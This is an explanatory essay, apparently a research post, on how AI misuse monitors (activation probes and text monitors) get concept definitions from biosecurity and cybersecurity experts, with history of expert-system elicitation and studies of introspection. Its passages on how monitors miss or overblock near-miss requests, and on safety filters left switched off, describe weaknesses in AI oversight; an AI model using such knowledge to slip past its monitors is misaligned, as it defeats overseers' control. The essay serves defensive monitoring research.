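# Eliciting Safety-Relevant Concept Definitions from Domain Experts for Model Monitoring

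## What does a model monitor need from a domain expert?

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces text in reply. The most capable ones, called frontier models, can help with serious work in biology and computer security, including harmful work. Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but users keep finding ways around the refusals, so developers also run monitors. A monitor examines a model's inputs, outputs or internal workings during use and flags those that match a target concept, such as "help with building a biological weapon". A flag may block the reply or send the conversation to a more careful system or a human reviewer.

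People do misuse AI models. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Its seven areas of harm include cyberattacks and biological misuse. Anthropic chose the most notable cases, so the report doesn't show how common such operations are. *Technical primer* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes many monitoring techniques as new and their limits as poorly understood.

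Someone has to define the concepts a monitor should detect. A concept definition can be a written rule, a set of examples, or both, and it determines which cases fall under the concept. Most adults could write a passable definition of an insult. Biosecurity and cybersecurity are harder because so much of the knowledge is dual use, meaning that it serves both legitimate and harmful ends. For example, a question about how a piece of malicious software spreads could come from a hospital's security team or from the people attacking the hospital. Developers go to domain experts because it takes a specialist to tell which of these questions have answers that would help an attacker.

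### Activations, probes and thresholds

A language model splits text into tokens, each a word or part of a word. For every token, the model's layers compute, in sequence, long lists of numbers called activations. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) points out that activations carry rich information about what the model is computing, but that people can't understand them by looking at the raw numbers. No entry is labeled "virus" or "password". The information is spread across many entries, and a fairly simple formula can often recover it.

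A probe is such a formula: a small classifier that developers train on a model's activations to detect whether a concept is present. The simplest sort, a linear probe, multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and adds a constant:

s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

Here x₁ to xₙ are the activations for one token at one chosen layer, w₁ to wₙ are the weights, b is the constant and s is the score. The monitor raises a flag if s is greater than a threshold t. For example, if a toy model has three activations, 2, −1 and 0.5, and the probe has weights 0.8, 0.3 and −0.4 and a constant of −0.5, the score is 1.6 − 0.3 − 0.2 − 0.5 = 0.6. The monitor would flag this text at a threshold of 0.5 but not at 0.7. For a whole message, the usual first approach is to average over the tokens. Many probes also convert the score to a range from 0 to 1, which changes the scale but not the ranking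 of cases.

Real probes are bigger than the toy example but still tiny compared with a language model, which has billions of adjustable numbers. One linear probe in *Beyond Linear Probes* (2025) has 5,377.

To set the monitor's weights, developers collect texts labelled 1 for harmful or 0 for harmless, run them through the language model, and record the activations. An optimisation procedure then adjusts the weights until the scores match the labels as closely as possible. The threshold is a separate choice. Lowering it reduces the false negative rate, which is the share of harmful cases that the monitor misses, but raises the false positive rate, which is the share of harmless cases that it wrongly flags.

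An ordinary probe's formula cannot take a written explanation as input, which is awkward for the expert. A virologist may have a precise and well-argued view of where the danger begins, but the probe can learn it only from the labelled texts.

### Monitors that read text and monitors that read activations

An internal monitor reads a model's activations, usually through probes, rather than only the visible text. The main alternative is a text monitor, which works from the visible words of the conversation. It is often a second language model prompted with a description of what to look for. This suits experts well, because they can write the definition in plain language and change it by editing a paragraph.

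Developers use probes mainly because they add little computation. Checking every conversation with a second, equally capable model could double the cost, according to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026). *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (Cunningham, Peng and colleagues) puts the extra computation at about 25% when the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku filters for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It uses 0.1% for a simple probe, but only as an illustration, since the true value depends on confidential details of the model. The model already computes its activations in order to reply, so a simple probe adds only a weighted sum of them.

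The evidence is mixed on how much accuracy is lost by using probes to save computation. In preliminary tests in *Beyond Linear Probes*, probes did better than several much larger text monitors. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) tested probes on conversations that could lead to significant harm, a broader concept than misuse. The probes needed about a millionth of the computation of the language models they were compared with. But with the threshold set to flag 1% of harmless conversations, the best probe caught 43% of the high-stakes ones, while the best language-model monitor caught 55%. Neither rate is high enough for a monitor working alone. McKenzie and colleagues suggest using a probe as a first filter over all traffic and a model that needs more computation to judge the uncertain cases.

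The two kinds of monitor are also becoming less distinct. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia et al., 2026) adds a short instruction after each of Claude's replies to have the model assess the conversation so far. The output is text, but most of the computation is already done, as with a probe.

### Where an expert's judgement can enter

A **written rule** is the obvious thing to ask a specialist for. A text monitor can use one almost unchanged, but developers have to turn it into example cases to train a probe. Cunningham and colleagues had Claude models generate about 70,000 prompts from a "constitution" setting out permitted and restricted kinds of content. Half the prompts sought information on biological weapons and half were harmless. This method is fast and lets a few pages of expert writing shape a very large training set. But where the document leaves a case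 open, the training set reflects the generating model's guess, and the expert may never find out.

Some methods connect the monitor more directly to a written definition of the concept. One method adds a question about the concept to the text before taking the activations. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) recommends this when developers can spare the extra computation, because the probe then learns from fewer examples. In GAVEL, a research project, people write logical rules over small detectable elements such as "create content" and "personal information". SC Media's *New AI security approach analyzes model internals* (2026) compares GAVEL to the shared rulesets that security teams already use to recognise attacks.

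Experts can also supply **example cases**. The most valuable are often hard negatives, harmless cases that closely resemble harmful ones. For Google DeepMind's Gemini probes, cybersecurity specialists assembled both the attack requests and the hard negatives, which include requests to explain how a well-known historical breach worked. An example can convey a distinction that the expert would struggle to state as a rule. But examples don't specify how to classify the cases that fall between them, so the training procedure will determine where the boundary lies.

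A third contribution is **labels** on cases that come from elsewhere, such as user traffic or a model's output. It matters who does the labelling. McKenzie and colleagues had GPT-4o, a language model, score each text from 1 to 10 for how much was at stake. They discarded texts that scored from 4 to 7 or were scored with low confidence, then checked a portion of the labels by hand and found high agreement. This is a sensible way to get clean data for a first study of a broad concept. But a specialist's opinion would have been most useful on the discarded texts, and the high agreement on clear cases is weak evidence that the model would label those texts correctly.

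Finally, an expert can choose or label the **test cases**, which decide what counts as success. Zhang and colleagues report that self-assessment flags 78% of potentially harmful conversations at a 1% false positive rate, where "potentially harmful" means that a stronger classifier, itself a prompted language model, had flagged the conversation. They probably had no practical alternative at the scale of Claude's traffic. Still, if both models make the same mistakes about what is dangerous, those mistakes won't lower the 78% figure. Similarly, a test set that developers generate from the same rule as the training set can show that the probe learned the rule, but not that the rule was right.

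### Why the exact boundary matters

Suppose a model handles a million exchanges and ten of them are harmful. A monitor catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. Those are much better error rates than the ones McKenzie and colleagues measured. But 0.1% of 999,990 is about 1,000, so the share of flags that are right is

9 / (9 + 1,000) ≈ 0.9%

and a reviewer would go through more than a hundred false alarms for each real case. Catching the tenth harmful exchange as well barely helps; the share rises to about 1%. Cutting the false positive rate to 0.01% takes it to about 8%. When harm is this rare, most of the improvement has to come from the harmless side of the boundary.

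The numbers in the example are invented but realistic. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its biological-weapons filters had been off for eleven months on the platforms where contractors rate and test its models. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Constantin, 2026) describes the search that followed, in which a Claude model checked about 133 million exchanges and flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. All but 62 of these came from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate attempts to test the safeguards. These figures don't give an exact rate, because a transcript can hold several exchanges and contractors are not ordinary users, but they suggest that real cases may be rare. As for false alarms, the system in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) flagged 0.05% of production traffic in a trial, or 500 exchanges in a million.

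A low overall false positive rate can hide errors concentrated in one group of users. Suppose 1,000 of the million exchanges are legitimate questions from virologists. A monitor that flagged all of them, and no other harmless exchange, would have a false positive rate of only 0.1%, but no virologist could use the model.

Something close to this happens in experiments. In *The Entanglement Wall*, Schwarz (2026) trained probes for five open models in a common way, on a broad mix of plainly harmful and plainly harmless requests. On a broad test, the probes almost always scored harmful requests above harmless ones. Schwarz then ran them on 70 matched pairs, each with one harmful and one harmless request on the same topic and in similar wording. With their thresholds unchanged, the probes caught 94% to 100% of the harmful requests but also blocked 69% to 99% of the harmless ones. They blocked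 few prompts in a standard set of 250 harmless prompts, so a developer who relied on that set would have missed the problem. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) reports a similar pattern for regulatory compliance, where the scores track a general impression of risk and not how the rule applies to the situation.

More encouragingly, probes that Schwarz trained on labels from matched pairs recovered the distinction in all three models he tested. The activations had contained the information all along, but training cases that drew the line in the right place had been missing. The percentages may not carry over to a frontier system, because the models were fairly small and the requests were written by language models, then reviewed by hand by Schwarz. But the experiment does suggest that expert effort is far more useful on near misses than on flagrant cases that anyone could label.

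Even with a perfect set of near misses, a monitor may lack the information it needs to label a request correctly. Schwarz treats the correct label as depending on the text of the request, the intent behind it, and the context of use, such as whether the person has authorisation. A monitor has only the text and whatever it reveals about intent and context. Two people can type the same question about a malicious program, one to contain it and one to deploy it. An expert who would want to know who is asking therefore has to settle for a definition that works without that knowledge, and decide whether it is worse to flag the first person or miss the second.

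### Getting the definition out of the expert

So the developer needs a boundary that is precise enough to label near misses consistently and is defined by what a monitor can observe. The expert has years of experience but probably hasn't written down such a boundary. Elicitation is a structured procedure for drawing knowledge out of an expert. A knowledge engineer asks the questions and puts the answers into a form a computer can use. The title goes back to the expert systems of the 1970s, which were programs meant to reproduce a specialist's decisions.

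The difficulty is tacit knowledge, which shows in what an expert does but which the expert cannot readily put into words. A security analyst may immediately sense that one of two nearly identical requests is wrong, then give a reason that applies equally to both. Writing down that reason gives the monitor a bad rule, while keeping only the verdict gives it one good label and no guidance on the next case. This leaves open whether an expert can supply a definition good enough for a monitor to use.

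## Why did expert-system builders struggle to get knowledge out of experts?

Most expert systems dealt with a narrow problem, such as diagnosing an infection, and stored the specialist's knowledge as if-then rules. Heatherton and Vikan (1990), in *An Introduction to Expert Systems and Knowledge Acquisition Techniques*, give a toy example: if it is raining outside, take an umbrella to work. Separate software, called the inference engine, linked the rules to reach a conclusion. In most projects, the rules came from interviewing a specialist.

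The classic case is MYCIN, which diagnosed blood infections and meningitis and recommended drugs. Edward Shortliffe began it in the 1970s as his doctoral thesis at Stanford, working with the medical school's infectious disease group. Feigenbaum (1977) gives one of its rules in *The Art of Artificial Intelligence*. If the culture comes from blood, the organism is gram-negative (the result of a standard staining test) and rod-shaped, and the patient is a "compromised host" (someone with weakened defences), then there is suggestive evidence that the organism is *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*. Every rule had a number for how confident the expert was in it.

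The program worked backwards from a goal, such as identifying the organism. It found the rules that could achieve that goal, then tried to establish each rule's conditions from other rules or by asking the doctor.

Feigenbaum describes the knowledge engineer's job as a loop of questioning the expert, writing rules, running the program on cases and taking the mistakes back to the expert. His example is PUFF, a system for interpreting lung tests, which his Stanford group built with a hospital in San Francisco. The engineers used 100 cases to get 55 rules from one lung specialist. The specialist was sometimes surprised and sometimes frustrated, because the program kept reaching wrong diagnoses that followed logically from the rules written so far.

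Shadbolt's *Eliciting Expertise* shows how a conversation with an expert became a rule. A geologist tells a knowledge engineer that he would look at a rock's grain size, and the engineer asks why. The geologist answers that coarse crystals mean the rock cooled slowly, deep inside the earth, and that geologists call such rocks plutonic. The resulting rule is that if grain size is large, then the rock is plutonic. Shadbolt notes that rules like this may need refining later. The rule omits the explanation about cooling and gives no size at which a grain counts as large, which another geologist could fill in without thinking but a program can't.

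### The knowledge acquisition bottleneck

People in the field came to call their central difficulty the "knowledge acquisition bottleneck". The phrase goes back to Feigenbaum's 1977 paper, where he wrote that acquiring domain knowledge "was the bottleneck problem" in building intelligent programs for practical use.

He started from experience at Stanford, which suggested that a program's performance depended mainly on how much specialist knowledge it contained, and much less on how sophisticated its reasoning was. The reasoning software was also reusable. PUFF, for example, ran on MYCIN's inference engine with the infection rules removed. So the slow part of a new project was adding the rules.

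Getting knowledge out of experts was slow because much of it was tacit. As Feigenbaum put it, an expert "knows more than he is aware of knowing". That was why doctors served internships and scientists apprenticed themselves to a supervisor. Still, he believed that a second person could uncover this knowledge by painstaking analysis, provided that the expert worked through many specific problems.

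Feigenbaum's remark about the bottleneck comes from a passage on how his group tried to obtain knowledge without relying on experts. Their program DENDRAL worked out a molecule's structure from its mass spectrum, a measurement of the pieces produced when an instrument breaks the molecule apart. DENDRAL needed rules for how molecules break, and a second program, META-DENDRAL, inferred such rules from the spectra of molecules whose structures chemists already knew. In some tests it recreated rules that the group had earlier obtained from experts, and for one family of complex molecules it found good rules before chemists had fully worked out the theory.

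META-DENDRAL did an early version of what a probe does when it learns from labelled texts. It had the right answers to learn from because the chemical structures were known. But no instrument can measure whether a question about a pathogen is dangerous, so a monitor's labels have to come from somebody's judgement.

### Rules without strategy or reasons

Clancey built a tutoring program, GUIDON, to teach medical students with MYCIN's rules. His *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, an edited version of a 1983 article, reports that the rules lacked much of what a student would need. This suggests that they did not contain everything MYCIN's experts knew.

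One thing missing from the rules was strategy. One MYCIN rule had five conditions, in this order: the infection is meningitis, the evidence is only circumstantial, the meningitis is bacterial, the patient is over 17, and the patient is an alcoholic. The order makes no logical difference, but MYCIN checked conditions in sequence and often had to ask the doctor about them, so the order controlled the consultation. The age condition was there to stop the program from asking whether a child was an alcoholic. The earlier conditions made the program establish whether the patient had meningitis, and whether it was bacterial, before considering particular bacteria. This is a sensible way to work through a diagnosis, but the people who wrote the rules never wrote it down as a strategy.

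Other orderings had no medical meaning. When several rules were relevant to the same goal, MYCIN tried them in the order people had typed them in. A student who saw the question about alcoholism come before the one about steroids couldn't tell whether the order reflected medical judgement or just the way the rules were numbered.

The rules also lacked reasons. One MYCIN rule was not to prescribe the antibiotic tetracycline to children under eight. The rule exists because the drug settles in growing bones and permanently blackens the teeth. MYCIN could apply the rule without this explanation, but a doctor who knows it can break the rule when the infection might kill the child. Clancey also recalls an outbreak of a fungal meningitis in the San Francisco Bay Area, where it didn't normally occur, after unusual winds carried the organism from the San Joaquin Valley. Doctors could make sense of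 the outbreak because they knew how the disease reached people, but MYCIN couldn't diagnose these cases with its rules.

MYCIN performed well without any of this. Clancey was trying to use its rules for teaching, a harder task than the one they were written for. His criticism matters most when cases are new or someone has to revise the rules, and both happen in misuse monitoring. If a biologist tells a developer to flag questions about a certain technique but doesn't say why, the developer can't tell whether a new technique belongs on the list.

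### Silence, textbook answers and spurious reasons

Clancey reports that physicians very often couldn't explain why the rules they followed were correct, or explained them so slowly and tentatively that they clearly weren't reciting steps they normally took. He thinks experts skip the intermediate steps because they are the same from one patient to the next, and skipping them is part of what makes an expert fast.

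As people get better at a task, they lose awareness of how they do it, so the best people to ask are often the least able to answer. The psychologist Paul Johnson called this the "paradox of expertise" in the early 1980s. Shadbolt separates two causes. Some knowledge, such as the ability to recognise a pattern, may never have been in words. Other knowledge started out as explicit instruction and became routine with practice, until the expert experienced a complicated decision as a hunch. In both cases the expert may tell the engineer something like "it is obviously the right thing to do". Waiting for a better answer might eventually work for knowledge that became routine, but there's less reason to expect it to work for knowledge that was never verbal.

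Engineers can notice when an expert gets stuck, but a fluent wrong answer is harder to catch. Shadbolt says that engineers commonly got a valid decision from an expert, followed by a spurious account of how the expert had reached it. *First generation expert systems* (1988), a review of elicitation methods, criticises system builders for relying too heavily on textbooks and on experts' own claims about how they solve problems.

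Clancey gives an example of a good rule with a false explanation. Low glucose in the spinal fluid is a sign of bacterial meningitis, and medical students long remembered this by thinking of bacteria eating the glucose. Biologists have discredited that explanation, but the sign is still useful. An engineer who recorded the explanation along with the sign, and worked out further rules from it, could end up with bad rules.

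These reports come from experienced practitioners, but they don't measure how often experts gave spurious reasons. Psychologists' experiments on how accurately people report their own reasons are a better guide to how far to trust experts' explanations.

### When engineer and expert meant different things

Even an accurate answer could change meaning when it was encoded in a program. Clancey found that the confidence numbers in MYCIN's rules, which looked like probabilities, generally mixed probability with a judgement of costs and benefits, including how important it was to consider the diagnosis when choosing a treatment. So a high number might mean that an organism was likely, or that it was less likely but disastrous to overlook. The same thing could easily happen if a developer asked a biosecurity expert to rate the danger of requests from 1 to 10. A 7 could mean a probable minor harm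 or an improbable catastrophe, and a probe trained on the ratings would treat them as equal.

The meanings of concepts also changed over time. MYCIN used the term "significance" for whether a laboratory finding deserved attention, but the term grew to cover both evidence of infection and the absence of contamination in the sample, a change Clancey calls concept broadening. The program could still reach correct conclusions, so the vagueness caused no visible problems until somebody had to understand or change the rules. When Clancey's team reorganised MYCIN's rules into a new system, NEOMYCIN, they needed many hours with the people who had written them to work out what the rules were for.

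The anthropologist Diana Forsythe did extended field research among the people who built expert systems. In *The construction of work in artificial intelligence* (1993), she describes how builders used the word "work" very selectively, and so systematically left things out when they talked about their own work. They were just as selective when they studied experts. She connects this to their systems' tendency to "fall off the knowledge cliff", the builders' phrase for failing suddenly outside the range the rules covered. The builders regarded this as a technical problem, but Forsythe thought their unstated assumptions were partly to blame.

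Johnson thinks experts can't say what they know, whereas she thinks they may be able to, but the engineer has already decided that it isn't part of the job. Better questions would help much more with the problem she describes than with the one he does. Both could be right. Forsythe and Buchanan (1989), in *Knowledge acquisition for expert systems*, report pitfalls in the engineers' interviewing technique and in their conceptual approach. Buchanan had helped to build DENDRAL, so the criticism came partly from within the field.

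Roy, in *Knowledge versus Knowledge Representation*, objects that Forsythe focuses too narrowly on the engineers. He argues that any formal notation commits its users to certain kinds of objects and ways of reasoning, which biases what they record. MYCIN offers some support for this. A white blood cell count is part of a complete blood count, but MYCIN's rule language could not express that relation, so even an engineer who asked all the right questions could not have recorded it.

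### Was the knowledge there to extract?

These complaints reflected a disagreement about what an interview does. On the transfer view, the expert already has the knowledge in their head, and the engineer's job is to move it into the computer intact. In *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, Clancey (1993) says he and his colleagues once held this view, and makes fun of it. Knowledge engineers were "like priests" who received the word from the experts above and passed it down unchanged to ordinary people as commandments. The engineers treated the program's mistakes as bugs, and expected that eventually there would be none left.

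In the early 1980s, many projects used rapid prototyping. The engineer interviewed the expert, immediately coded the answers as rules, and let the expert correct the result. Benjamins, Fensel and colleagues write in *Making Knowledge Engineering Technology Work* that this approach failed to deliver high-quality systems, and that researchers reacted by developing more principled methods.

KADS, which Joost Breuker, Bob Wielinga and others developed in Amsterdam, was the best known of these. Its users built a model of the expertise before they chose a programming notation or wrote any code. The model described the kinds of things the expert reasoned about, the inferences that connected them, and the order of the steps. In *Knowledge Engineering*, Studer, Benjamins and Fensel describe the field's change in approach as a paradigm shift from transferring knowledge to modelling it. On the modelling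 view, the expert and the engineer together create a model that didn't exist before.

One rule in MYCIN linked steroid treatment to certain bacteria. Clancey added a plan (consider factors that widen the range of possible causes), a category (steroids are one of several things that weaken a patient's defences) and a reason (steroids suppress the immune response, so bacteria that normally live in the body can cause an infection). The people who wrote the rule hadn't recorded any of this. Clancey pieced it together by studying the rules and talking to physicians, so the result can hardly be called a copy of any expert's knowledge.

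By 1993 his view had shifted further. In the 1970s he had labelled his printout of the rules "What Mycin Knows", but he now thought "Our representations of what Drs. Shortliffe, Blum, and Yu know" would have been more accurate. In 1983 he had hoped that a better notation would prevent concept broadening, but he now regarded such broadening as an inherent part of how representations change.

The two views lead to different predictions about a definition that a developer gets by interviewing, say, a virologist. If the transfer view is right, the definition is a copy, perhaps with gaps, of one she already has in mind. Two competent engineers who interview her should draw nearly the same boundary between safe and dangerous requests, and each further interview should change the definition less. She can also check the definition by reading it and comparing it with her own.

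If the modelling view is right, there may be no boundary until the conversation produces one. Different engineers could then get different boundaries from the same virologist, depending on what they asked and how they planned to use the definition. Her approval would show that she finds the wording reasonable, but the definition might still not match how she would judge actual requests. The developer would have to test the definition on cases and expect to keep revising it as its uses changed.

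PUFF fits both views. The lung specialist's surprise at the program's mistakes could mean that the rules were an incomplete copy of what the specialist knew, or that the specialist was working out a position for the first time. From the record, I think the right view depends on the task. A lung specialist routinely interprets test results, so there was a settled practice to capture. Few virologists have ever had to decide which questions a language model may answer, so there is probably less to extract, and the modelling view looks closer to the truth.

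Modelling is still hard, and it isn't always worth the trouble. *First generation expert systems* found in 1988 that no project had yet produced a complete and sound methodology. Clancey warned that this kind of analysis turns experts into taxonomists of their own knowledge, and that they may need a lot of help. He also noticed that spelling everything out can make a program less robust. NEOMYCIN had a rule of thumb to ask general questions before specific ones. If the engineers replaced it with the exact conditions that justify it, such as that the doctor is in a hurry and the finding is rare, the program would have to know whether the doctor was in a hurry. Without that information, it would fail to apply the rule where it was useful. A very precise definition of misuse could fail in the same way if it depended on who is asking.

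Some builders eventually stopped asking experts for explanations and instead had them correct the program's conclusions on individual cases. This approach, called ripple-down rules, grew out of the work of maintaining GARVAN-ES1, a system for interpreting thyroid tests.

### Where expert systems succeeded

Some of these systems were very good. In a preliminary evaluation outside the clinic, a majority of an expert panel rated MYCIN's decisions as the same as or as good as their own in 90% of cases. PUFF took under 50 hours of the specialist's time to build. On 150 new cases, its diagnoses matched those of experts about 90% to 100% of the time, depending on the disease and on how closely the severity had to match. This shows that the rules reproduced expert judgement, which could itself be wrong. Chemists used DENDRAL routinely, and within its specialities it was usually faster and more accurate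 than human experts.

The three successful systems all answered questions that specialists already dealt with in their work, and their builders could test them against expert opinions or known structures. DENDRAL and PUFF also took much of their input from instruments, as measurements of a known kind. DENDRAL was competitive with experts only on the few families of molecules that its chemists had given it knowledge about.

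By the mid-1980s, expectations for expert systems far exceeded this record. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986), in *Expert Systems*, compared those expectations with the results of actual projects and proposed guidelines for choosing suitable applications. Heatherton and Vikan collect several lists of such guidelines. In one, the system builder Donald Waterman requires that genuine experts exist, that they agree on solutions, and that the task doesn't need common sense. Another warns against decisions that involve the latest technology or that experts find controversial. Heatherton and Vikan also cite two writers who thought these lists were too restrictive.

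D'Agapeyeff, a practitioner, took a more relaxed view. In *The nature of expertise and its elicitation for business expert systems*, he complained that AI researchers regarded elicitation as extremely onerous. His company, Expertech, worked on the assumption that elicitation could be fairly simple, rather difficult or virtually impossible, depending on the expert and the expertise.

Monitoring a language model for misuse fits these lists poorly, because the technology is new and judging free-text requests takes some common sense. The successes are also less reassuring than they look, because Waterman's list requires that the experts be able to articulate their methods. Builders who followed his advice would have avoided the fields where the bottleneck was worst.

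## How accurately can experts report the basis of their own judgements?

Waterman's requirement that experts be able to articulate their methods is hard to check in an interview, because a true account of a judgement may sound the same as a plausible invented one. Psychologists can tell the two apart in the laboratory by changing something that influences people's judgements and then asking those people what influenced them.

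### Naming the wrong causes

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, collected many such experiments and ran several of their own. In one, 81 students memorised word pairs such as "ocean-moon" and later had to name, for example, a detergent. Learning the pairs doubled the share of students who gave the answers the pairs were meant to prompt, such as Tide, from 10% to 20% on average. Nearly all the students could still recall the pairs, but they almost never mentioned them when explaining their answers. Instead, they said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that they liked the box.

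In another experiment, 52 passers-by judged the quality of four pairs of stockings laid in a row. The pairs were identical, but people chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason for their choice, and almost everyone denied that it could have mattered.

People also credited causes that had no effect. A group of 152 students read an upsetting scene from a John Updike novel, and some got a version without a description of a baby's messy crib. Removing the description made no detectable difference to how moving the students found the scene. Yet 86% of those who had read the description said it had increased the scene's impact.

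A 1931 experiment by Maier shows that people can both overlook what influenced them and credit something that didn't. People had to tie together two cords that hung too far apart to reach at the same time. The hard solution was to attach a weight to one cord and swing it. When people were stuck, Maier casually set a cord moving, and they typically found the solution within 45 seconds. Under a third mentioned this hint, even after persistent questioning. Maier also showed some people a useless hint before the useful one. All of them said the useless hint had helped and the useful one hadn't.

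Nisbett and Wilson propose that people asked for a reason judge what would be a plausible cause, using theories they share with everyone around them, rather than looking back at what happened in their minds. Nisbett and Bellows tested this by varying five details in a long file on an applicant for a counselling job, such as whether she had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk. Women read the file, rated the applicant on four qualities and said how much each detail had affected each rating.

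For ratings of intelligence, the readers' reports correlated at 0.94 with the true effects, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. For likeability, sympathy and flexibility, the correlations were −0.31, 0.14 and 0.11. A separate group of observers, who never saw the file, guessed how such details would affect their own judgements. Their guesses were very close to the readers' reports and about as accurate on each quality. So the readers seemed to know no more about the causes of their judgements than people who hadn't made any. Critics later objected to the statistics, and a reanalysis of the same data found that the readers did have some access to their own reasons.

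Nisbett and Wilson also acknowledged that they had picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong, and that some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly. They wrote that their studies couldn't show that people are never accurate.

A biologist who explains why a request is dangerous may be giving the reason any biologist would give, rather than the reason she judged it dangerous. This is the most worrying problem for someone interviewing an expert.

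### What people can report

*Verbal Reports as Data* (Ericsson and Simon, 1980) replied that accuracy depends on what people are asked to report and when. In their account, people can report what is in short-term memory, which holds the few things they are attending to. Someone multiplying 17 by 45 in their head may be able to report the intermediate result 315 (7 × 45) because they had to hold it in mind, while someone adding 3 and 4 can report only the answer.

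With practice, more tasks become as automatic as adding 3 and 4. Ericsson and Simon compare a well-practised skill to a compiled computer program, which runs faster but no longer makes its intermediate steps available. Recognition similarly leaves only its result in short-term memory, and may take only a twentieth to a tenth of a second. This could explain Johnson's paradox of expertise, since an analyst who recognises an attack at a glance may have no memory of which features they recognised it by.

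One criticism of Nisbett and Wilson's review is that many of the questions in it asked people about things they had never had in mind. In one experiment, the experimenter told people that they had accepted more electric shock than average and asked why. They hadn't been comparing themselves with the average during the shocks, so they had to make up a theory. Other studies asked people how they would have reacted to something that hadn't happened, or waited too long before asking.

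Reports made during a task did much better. Verplanck and Oskamp had people sort cards into two piles and state the rule they were using each time. When the experimenters rewarded correct sorting, people put 71.8% of the cards in the right pile but stated a correct or nearly equivalent rule only 48.4% of the time. This looked like evidence that they were following rules they couldn't state. Dulany and O'Connell pointed out that people who had no idea would still be right half the time. If k is the share of trials on which they really knew the answer, then

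k + (1 − k)/2 = 0.718, so k = 0.436

which is close to the share of correct rules. Lucky guesses could account for the gap. In Dulany and O'Connell's own analysis, people put the card where their stated rule said it should go on all but 11 of 34,408 trials.

Ericsson and Simon also re-examined Maier's results. Everyone who described reaching the pendulum solution in more than one step mentioned the hint. The people who didn't mention it had experienced the solution all at once, so there may have been no intermediate step for them to remember.

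The two sides agree on more than their titles suggest. Nisbett and Wilson accept that people know what they are attending to, what they plan to do, and often the intermediate results of their thinking. They expect people to name a cause correctly when it is noticeable and plausible and there are few plausible alternatives. Ericsson and Simon accept that people often theorise when they have to explain themselves, but trust reports of what someone was attending to on a particular occasion if they are given at the time or immediately afterwards.

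But an expert can accurately report what was on their mind and still be wrong about what caused their judgement. A virologist may correctly report that she noticed the name of a technique in a request, but be wrong that the name decided her verdict. Ericsson and Simon's conditions do much more to support her report of what she noticed than her explanation of her verdict.

Pressing people to explain a judgement can make their reports less accurate. Ericsson and Simon describe a boy who had learned to predict from patterns whether he would win on a wheel of fortune. When the experimenters asked how the winning patterns differed from the losing ones, he said, accurately, that he didn't know. They kept asking, and he eventually gave a description that didn't fit the patterns.

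### What specialists leave out

Most participants in these experiments were students doing unfamiliar tasks. Surgeons are a better comparison for a biosecurity expert, because they have years of practice and many regularly explain their work to trainees. *Assessing the teaching of procedural skills* (Sullivan, Ortega and colleagues, 2008) filmed three colorectal surgeons teaching a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a flexible camera. All three had a reputation in their department as outstanding teachers. The researchers told them to think aloud and be as thorough as possible.

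Afterwards the lead researcher interviewed the surgeons in detail about the videos, a procedure called cognitive task analysis. The team used the interviews to list 26 essential steps and 16 decisions. (The number of decisions is 14 in the paper's text and results table but 16 in its abstract and appendix, and 16 fits the percentages better.) The team then checked how much of the list each surgeon had mentioned while teaching.

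| Surgeon | Steps mentioned | Steps with an explanation of how to do them | Decisions described |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 61% | 50% | 43% |
| B | 46% | 30% | 25% |
| C | 50% | 26% | 38% |

The decisions on the list included how hard the surgeon can push without causing harm. This is the sort of boundary a trainee most needs to know, and it resembles what a developer wants from a biosecurity expert.

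Sullivan and colleagues acknowledge that the study had no independent standard for a complete description, so the list came from the same three surgeons. If one surgeon mentioned a step that another never used, it would count as an omission by the second surgeon. Only one person did the interviews, and another interviewer might have produced a different list.

Researchers brought in three more surgeons to help with this problem in a later study of cricothyrotomy, an emergency opening of the airway through the neck. *The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014) reports that three experts teaching the procedure left out 71% of the relevant clinical knowledge, 51% of the actions and 73% of the decisions on the resulting list. They explained how to carry out an action only 13% of the time. Prompting raised the average share of the list that the experts recalled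 in an interview from 44% to 66%.

People leave out just as much when they describe purely mental work as when they describe surgery, which might be unusually hard to describe because it depends partly on the hands. *Experimental design and analysis strategies* (Feldon, 2007) studied people at various levels of expertise as they designed psychology experiments and evaluated the results. They described their overall strategies clearly but omitted at least 48% of the steps they had taken. *Do psychology researchers tell it like it is?* (Feldon, 2010) found that researchers' explanations of their own problem-solving were largely inaccurate. Inaccurate statements were more common when the work involved more abstract thinking, such as sizing up a situation. Deciding whether a request is dangerous probably involves a lot of abstract thinking.

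*The Use of Cognitive Task Analysis to Improve Instructional Descriptions of Procedures* (Clark, Pugh and colleagues, 2012) reports that research in a variety of fields suggests experts often omit critical information about their judgements and decisions. The two surgical studies that give percentages each measured only three teachers and counted omissions against a list the researchers had made themselves, so the exact figures are less reliable. Still, the figures would have to be very wrong for these results to show that experts give complete accounts.

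### A formula that beat the clinicians it imitated

If experts can't fully describe how they judge, one alternative is to infer this from their judgements. Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, did this with 29 clinical psychologists. Each had rated how likely 861 psychiatric patients were to be psychotic rather than neurotic, seeing only the patients' scores on 11 scales of the MMPI, a personality questionnaire.

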